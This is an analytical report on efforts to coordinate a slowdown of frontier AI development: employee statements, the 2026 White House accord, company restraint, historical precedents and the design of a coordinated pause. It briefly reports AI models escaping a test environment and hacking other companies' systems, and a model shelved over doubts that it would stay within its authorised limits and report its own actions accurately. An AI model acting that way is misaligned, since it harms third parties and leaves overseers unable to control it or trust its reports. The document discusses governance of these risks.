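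Still, the proposal would break the loop that worries Favaro and Clark, in which a company uses its best model to build the next one. The leader would give up less than in a full pause, since it could keep selling that model and doing research with older tools. But outsiders would have trouble checking which model its researchers were using. Howard would rather open AI research to as many people as possible than slow it down. He objects that Anthropic was inconsistent in warning about self-improvement while using its own top model for frontier research. Favaro and Clark do not consider giving that up, and it is hard to see why a company with their worries wouldn't at least discuss it.

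### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not yet exist.

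The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number of signers at 1,224 a day after publication and reproduces a count by company: 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI, and 199 from Google and its AI division DeepMind. These are about 10%, 3% and 2% of the employees each company has on LinkedIn. A remarkable number of senior people signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

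The signers didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. They named no event or capability that should trigger a slowdown and promised nothing about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause immediately.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the wording far too soft. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. In reply, thezvi says that fewer people would have signed a stronger statement, and that people who disagree about the size of the danger can still support the same preparations. That seems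 right, but the hard disagreements will be about when to use the tools, when a slowdown would cost particular companies a great deal of money, and the statement doesn't show how the signers would divide then.

Pachocki went further in a personal essay, "An Alien Mind", in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as believing that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" for anyone who understood the stakes. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap. The wording "for much longer" is compatible with continuing at full speed for a while, and Pachocki was writing to persuade other people, although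 he has more influence over OpenAI's pace than almost anyone. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to AI capability.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and said he believed the company was trying its best.

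### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

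The companies largely wrote the text themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a White House state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

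Mascellino (2026) details the accord's four points in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on dates with the government in December.

| Point | What each company promises | Dates agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
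| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in training and in use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems | A plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
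| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. On 4 October he announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has followed up by obtaining the December dates, but the accord gives it no power to inspect or fine companies. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving their customers and might, in principle, treat a broken safety pledge as deception. But Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that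 would deal with misuse of AI.

None of the accord's four points limits how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. The signatories had already taken or promised some of the measures, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord therefore probably changes most at the companies that had done the least.

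The audits also do little to reassure rivals, because the auditors report to the audited company's board. Unless companies publish the findings or share them at the regular meetings on safety standards they also agreed to, OpenAI, for example, will learn little about Anthropic's precautions.

People who had backed the accord disagreed about it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to a standard for self-regulation but sees open questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in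 the race itself would reduce the risks.

The December dates improve on the Seoul promises. By January anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. However, the auditor may not see enough of the company's private work to find anything. The text also states that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later, and a legislature could then start from a draft that six companies had already accepted.

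### Decisions that cost a company something

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software. The company used it for defence instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems, so people could start repairing them before attackers had a similar tool. This was restraint by a single company, and it meant giving up sales, at least for a time.

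Anthropic's restraint may also have affected other companies, through the government's response. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how an administration that had promised to free AI from government constraints began preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Over the next few months, Anthropic had to suspend two newer models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. None of the voluntary pledges had held back models at two competing companies in so short a time. But the sequence doesn't prove that restraint was the cause. Officials were probably reacting to the hacking ability that Anthropic had disclosed, and they might have acted the same way, or faster, if Anthropic had put the model on sale.

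In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Axios later described the halt as covering parts of its frontier development. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the research model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. The halt was only partial, since GPT-6 Astra still came out within a couple of months. It also came late, since executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-in, according to a report *The New York Times* published on the day of the White House accord.

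The incident also tested OpenAI's pledge to pause development at the risk level its safety policy calls "critical" until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, and OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. OpenAI itself decides whether the level has been reached, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept its promise.

In September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

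OpenAI made a real sacrifice by cancelling a launch that was weeks away, but its commercial interest alone might have been enough to justify the decision. Customers have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and another break-in would have been disastrous for OpenAI's reputation. Withholding Mythos is a better test of restraint, because that model's danger came from how well it worked.

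A company can also release a model but hold back one dangerous ability, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. How much this achieves depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would have scored 90% on a hacking test but scores 80% after the removal, while its predecessor scored 30%. The removal doubles the new model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but takes away only a sixth of its improvement over the predecessor, so attackers would still find it far more useful than the older model.

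The method suits a company that publishes its models' weights, because users can remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse requests but can't recover knowledge the model never learned. They can still try to add that knowledge through further training.

### Self-interest and the behaviour of others

Many critics doubted the motives behind the calls for joint rules. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* days after confidentially filing to go public, at a valuation close to a trillion dollars. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both pointed to the timing. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call for a slowdown was genuine and says one is "literally impossible", if only because Musk would never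 agree to it. Describing a product as almost too powerful to control also advertises it. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's essay, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

A company can sincerely support a rule and still benefit from it. If all developers halted development, the current leaders would stay ahead. Requirements such as audits also burden small companies more than large ones, because much of the cost is the same for both. Smaller developers had reason to be suspicious in August 2026, when the White House worked out a voluntary framework for frontier models with the biggest companies and kept its contents private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were unhappy about it. The September accord is open to a similar complaint, since Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang,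 whose company sells chips to most of the industry, helped promote it. But the accord binds only those who signed, so it puts no burden on a small competitor unless a government later makes it compulsory.

A firm that truly fears a catastrophe also benefits from a common rule, so its motives alone can't settle whether the rule is good. Its actions when a legislature considers a particular binding rule are better evidence. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of a long habit of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was preparing safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, but this doesn't answer the charge. A few weeks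 later, OpenAI promised at the White House to hire an outside auditor voluntarily, which suggests that it objected less to audits than to being required to have them. It may also have wanted to avoid a different rule in every state.

Anthropic defends its revised policy partly on the ground that others would continue if it stopped. OpenAI and any other developer can use the same excuse, and each one that continues becomes part of the reason the others give for continuing. The same is true of countries. In September, Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and Chinese officials can say the same about the United States.

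Any developer can use the excuse that pausing alone would not slow the frontier. This is mostly true for a developer well behind the frontier. It is much less convincing from a company at or near the frontier, whose pause could delay progress there by up to the length of its lead. Anthropic's revised policy partly reflects this by keeping open the possibility of a delay if Anthropic leads and the danger is great, though Anthropic alone judges whether both conditions hold.

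## Has collective action ever changed a technology's course?

An AI company that defends its pace by pointing to its rivals is claiming that a few other firms would build the technology anyway. Technological determinists extend this claim to everyone. They hold that somebody will build any technology that is feasible and useful enough, and that laws and treaties can change little except when it is built.

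Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this view to AI. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor. Their main evidence is that inventors working independently have repeatedly invented the same thing. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Whole civilisations converge too. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, professional armies and tax collectors.

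Barnett and colleagues also discuss the technologies that people did restrain. They say nuclear power was easy to hold back because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, so they think one generation without it proves little. They think bans fail when a technology offers a quick advantage that nothing else can provide, and they put AI in this group. Their examples are nuclear weapons, the encryption software that the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s, and the industrial machinery that Britain tried to keep from its competitors in the early nineteenth century.

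Simultaneous invention is good evidence against individual restraint. If Bell had abandoned the telephone, Gray would have produced one. It is much weaker evidence against collective action, because nobody was trying to stop either inventor. Nuclear weapons don't clearly support determinism either. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine do today, although many more could build them. American promises to defend allies and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 probably explain some of the difference. Barnett and colleagues also allow that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. That is a large concession, because steering a technology mostly consists of delaying and regulating it. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, replied that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

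In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more careful version of determinism that specifies when it should hold. He argued that societies have a lot of freedom over technology when they face little pressure to compete. When states compete hard for military or economic advantage, those that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, and eventually they copy it or succumb, even if nobody wants this result. Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept out most Western technology for two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853 the country began to industrialise within a generation. If Dafoe is right, agreements should hold where rivalry is weak and fail where it is strong, which can be tested against the historical record.

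### Biologists halt their own experiments

In the early 1970s Paul Berg's group at Stanford was learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worked with SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells cancerous in culture. Other scientists feared that its genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg called off the experiments in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

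Berg's restraint was purely individual, and it did not slow the field. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. But when worried colleagues appealed to the US National Academy of Sciences that year, the Academy asked Berg for advice, and his earlier decision can only have helped his credibility.

In July 1974, the journal *Science* published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, signed by Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer. The signers asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that the danger had not been demonstrated. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so anyone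 who complied could expect a decision within months.

Nobody inspected laboratories, but every scientist observed the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A secret breach might have escaped notice, but a scientist had little to gain from an experiment that would be awkward to publish. Scientists also faced outside pressure. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the deferred experiments, and Peterson reports that one supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for such work.

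In February 1975, 83 molecular biologists from the United States and 50 from elsewhere met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. They argued hard until someone suggested grading experiments by risk, so they no longer had to accept or reject the whole field. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, stayed off limits. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory.

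In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines. They required one grade of weakened bacteria to have an expected survival rate of no more than about one in 100 million in the outside environment. The guidelines at first bound only scientists with NIH funding (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Other federal agencies then imposed them on the researchers they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

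Researchers who broke the NIH rules on recombinant DNA could lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that an agency that paid for most of the research should not also regulate it. His worry about regulatory capture was fair, but NIH's power to punish researchers came from that funding.

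NIH loosened the rules as experience accumulated without accidents. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted that strain. LeRoy Walters, a member of the committee that oversaw the guidelines, estimates that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH at the time.

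Collective action changed how scientists worked and, for a short time, how fast. It didn't prevent anything that scientists still wanted to do once they thought it was safe, which is what a determinist would expect. The absence of accidents is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because most of the research turned out to be harmless anyway.

### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. World production of the main CFCs fell for some years, then climbed again in the 1980s as other uses grew. These countries had acted without any assurance that others would do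 the same, and their action delayed the problem somewhat.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed in 1987, required richer countries to cut their CFC consumption in stages to half its 1986 level. Producers could exceed their production limit by up to 15% of the 1986 level, partly to supply poorer countries, which had ten more years to comply. Each member had to report its production, imports and exports every year.

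A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could in principle benefit from a healthy ozone layer while still selling CFCs. The treaty discouraged this by barring members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. If staying out saves a country 10 and each member's trade ban costs it 2, the country gains by staying out when there are four members but loses when there are six. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Poorer countries also wanted help with the cost of switching, so in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund, which has since received more than four billion dollars from richer members. Every country eventually joined the treaty.

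Hardly any CFC substitutes for refrigeration were on sale in 1987, though substitutes are the usual explanation for this success. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped researching them around 1980 because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs stayed legal. It publicly backed international limits in 1986, and in March 1988, six months after the treaty, it promised to stop making CFCs. The prospect of regulation did a lot to create the substitutes that then made stricter regulation affordable.

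The treaty could use those substitutes because its members can tighten it quickly. Under most treaties a change binds only the states that ratify it. For chemicals already on its lists, the Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure called adjustment:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The members try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a two-thirds majority decides.
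3. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the clause that *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces.

At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for half of the members' consumption, which favoured the big industrial countries. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that condition with separate majorities of poorer and richer members. In a typical case, recorded in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the members agreed adjustments on 7 December 1995, and those to three of the treaty's lists bound every member from 5 August 1996. The members used adjustments to turn the original 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and then, at Copenhagen in 1992, brought the richer countries' deadline forward to 1996.

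Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which is much slower. In 2016 the members agreed on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that warm the climate, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists can check compliance without relying on honest reporting, because they can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one type had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell back. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization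 fears losing the ability to track the recovery.

The treaty also has a gap, since it exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more of these chemicals escape into the air than scientists had expected. Those leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

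The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that collective action can end the use of a profitable technology, but the problem it addressed was easier than it looks. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring more than a trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States therefore had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, unlike a country in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty brought in countries with less to gain, and without them the ozone layer would have recovered much more slowly, if at all.

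### A ban without inspectors

In June 1982 the NIH committee on recombinant DNA considered forbidding the technique's use in biological weapons. Johnson reports that the committee decided the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered this. By then Soviet laboratories were using the technique to make more dangerous germs.

The convention grew out of a decision by the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other state, and the country destroyed its stocks by 1973. Nixon's advisers thought germs were unreliable on the battlefield and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states were learning from the American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon's announcement revived a British proposal for a treaty, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1971.

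The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and more than 180 states now belong. It came into force in 1975 without inspections or any other routine check on compliance. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft this ban and at about the same time began hugely expanding its secret biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir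 Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Members later spent six years negotiating a draft that would add inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of honest drug companies. Both objections had some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax.

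Dafoe's theory explains the Soviet case well, since fierce rivalry defeated the ban. It explains the American case less well, because the United States was in the same rivalry and gave the weapons up. The two governments differed in how useful they thought biological weapons would be. Nixon changed American policy before any other country was bound, so that change came from individual restraint. His restraint also made the treaty possible, but neither stopped the Soviet programme. The convention's defenders can still point out that no state now openly claims a right to these weapons, and that a secret programme is harder to staff and test.

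### The first gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made editing human embryos feasible in the 2010s. A child born from an edited embryo would pass the changes on to its descendants. In March 2015 a group of scientists that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, strongly discouraged anyone from creating such a child. That December an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

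The declaration was not legally binding and named no one to enforce it, though many countries already had their own laws. It relied on scientists to disapprove of colleagues who ignored it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans, and at least one had objected to him privately, but none alerted the authorities in time to stop him.

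The reaction was much stronger than the original norm. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. In 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a moratorium that governments would adopt. Berg had apparently concluded that what had worked among biologists in 1974 was no longer enough.

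Thousands of scientists could have done what He Jiankui did, and nearly all of them held back. A norm that depends on individual choices can still fail when compliance is very high. If 1,000 laboratories each independently have a one in a thousand chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 63%. He's breach harmed or endangered three children but did not make further breaches more likely, and the norm survived. It may not hold indefinitely. In 2025 at least two American start-ups said they were researching embryo editing.

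### What success depended on

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Case | Few actors? | Visible violations? | Substitutes? | Military value? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories, but one main funder | Partly, through publication | Weakened bacteria, within a few years | Unproven in 1974 | Pause held; research delayed by 2–3 years at most |
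| CFCs | Few producers | Yes, in the air | On sale a few years after the treaty | None | About 99% phased out |
| Biological weapons | Few states with large programmes | No | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Disputed | US programme ended; Soviet programme grew |
| Edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if someone talks | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | None in the near term | Three known births, then stricter laws |

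Having few actors helped but wasn't necessary. Recombinant DNA had hundreds of potential violators, and NIH could influence most of them because they needed its funding. It matters more whether somebody controls something that all the actors need. Visibility best explains the different outcomes for CFCs and biological weapons, since the Soviet government could not have hidden a comparable quantity of CFCs for long. A treaty can still succeed if substitutes don't exist at the start, because it can help create them.

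Four cases can't establish much more than this. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and the table covers at most four of them. The cases are also famous, and people who write about governing technology often cite Montreal. A fairer test would count the successes among all the technologies that organised groups tried to restrain, probably including many failed attempts that are now forgotten.

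The examples that Barnett and colleagues use have the opposite bias. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out technologies that were feasible but that everybody left alone, which are easy to overlook because they never led to patent disputes. Their examples of failed bans also leave out bans that worked so well that they no longer attract attention, such as the one on leaded petrol. A century ago leaded petrol looked like the obvious way to make engines run smoothly, and now no country sells it for cars.

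None of the four cases shows people giving up a transformative technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers changed the refrigerant, but people still used refrigerators. Recombinant DNA comes closest, but researchers held back only briefly. The record therefore gives more reason for optimism about changing how people build and use a powerful technology than about persuading them to do without one.

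### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has fairly few actors, which makes collective action easier. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and six of the most important firms have met together at the White House. Most of them buy chips from the same supplier, which might impose conditions on its customers as the enzyme company did in 1974. But this advantage will probably shrink, because developers outside the leading group can copy a strong model's outputs, and the number of actors is no longer small once a company publishes a model's weights.

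AI development is probably easier to detect than biological weapons work but harder to detect than CFC production. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses as much electricity as a town and is visible in satellite images. However, outside observers cannot see what its chips are computing, and the same hardware can switch within a day from serving customers to training a forbidden model, much as a fermenter can switch from making vaccine to making anthrax. An AI agreement would need checks designed for the purpose, because violations would not leave traces in the atmosphere as CFC emissions do.

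The argument about substitutes depends on what people want from AI. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI that replaces workers will always beat AI that assists them, which is hard to dispute when a buyer wants work done without workers. But someone who wants a new drug or a better weather forecast may do just as well with a specialised system that can't do anything else. AI therefore has few good substitutes if the aim is to restrain automation in general, but more if the aim is to avoid a few especially dangerous abilities. The example of DuPont also suggests that companies would work harder on safer designs if they expected a rule to reward them.

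Military value is the factor least favorable to restraining AI. Governments already see AI as a source of power over their rivals, and Dafoe expects determinism to hold in that situation. The advantage could also arrive within years, unlike any advantage from cloning. But Nixon's advisers doubted the usefulness of biological weapons partly because a commander can't control where germs spread, and generals may have similar doubts about an AI system that exceeds its orders. Those doubts would weaken as engineers made the systems more reliable at following orders.

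Countries can agree to limit even weapons of high military value. In May 1972, a month after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles, which both considered far more useful than biological weapons. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the agreement largely held.

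## What stands in the way of a binding agreement?

AI has no unit that is as easy to count as a missile silo, so negotiators would have to decide what to limit before they could argue about how much. An agreement to slow AI down or cap its abilities has to settle at least six points:

- the trigger, which puts the limit into effect
- the yardstick, which shows how close a model is to the limit
- the members, whether companies or countries
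- verification, meaning how members check on one another
- the penalty for a breach
- the condition that lifts the limit

A weakness in one part of an agreement undermines the others. If only the developer can measure what the agreement limits, nobody else can verify compliance, and penalties are useless because nobody can prove a breach. Companies will also hesitate to join without a clear condition for lifting the limit, because they can't tell whether it will hold them back for three months or ten years.

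### A pause that starts with a failed test

The fullest design for a pause among companies comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. Unlike the pause that the open letter of that year requested, theirs starts only when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

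1. Developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
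5. Work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

The duty on other developers is the most important part of the scheme, because a company that stopped alone might only let a rival take the lead.

Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a model has to be to fail, or how alike two models have to be to count as similar. A broad definition of similarity would stop the whole industry whenever one model failed, while a narrow one would let the other developers continue. False alarms also matter more when any failure can stop everyone. If developers test ten harmless models a year and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one needless pause is about 40%. Making the tests easier to pass would lower that chance but let through a larger number of dangerous models.

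The scheme can rest on anything from goodwill to law, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and outside critics | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with financial penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
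| Mutual auditor | A contract between each developer and the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A statute, with fines | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest to start and the least reliable. They think a mutual auditor, shared by all the companies, comes close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually. The shared auditor would apply the same tests to every company and see enough of each one's work to notice some breaches. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire auditors, but the accord doesn't require them to hire the same one. It also doesn't require an auditor who finds a danger at one company to warn the others, or require anyone to stop.

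Contracts are also a weak constraint, because courts often award damages for a broken promise instead of forcing a company to keep it. A developer can therefore choose to break its promise and pay the damages. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might fake a failed test to delay its rivals, and if companies use different auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, which should at least make faking riskier. They also worry that developers could keep improving their methods during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended.

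### Why antitrust law may forbid a pause

The companies' lawyers would probably object before any agreement began, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges apply it in two ways. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering any justification. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, a prosecutor has to prove only that they agreed, and the bakers can't defend the agreement by showing that it improved their customers' health.

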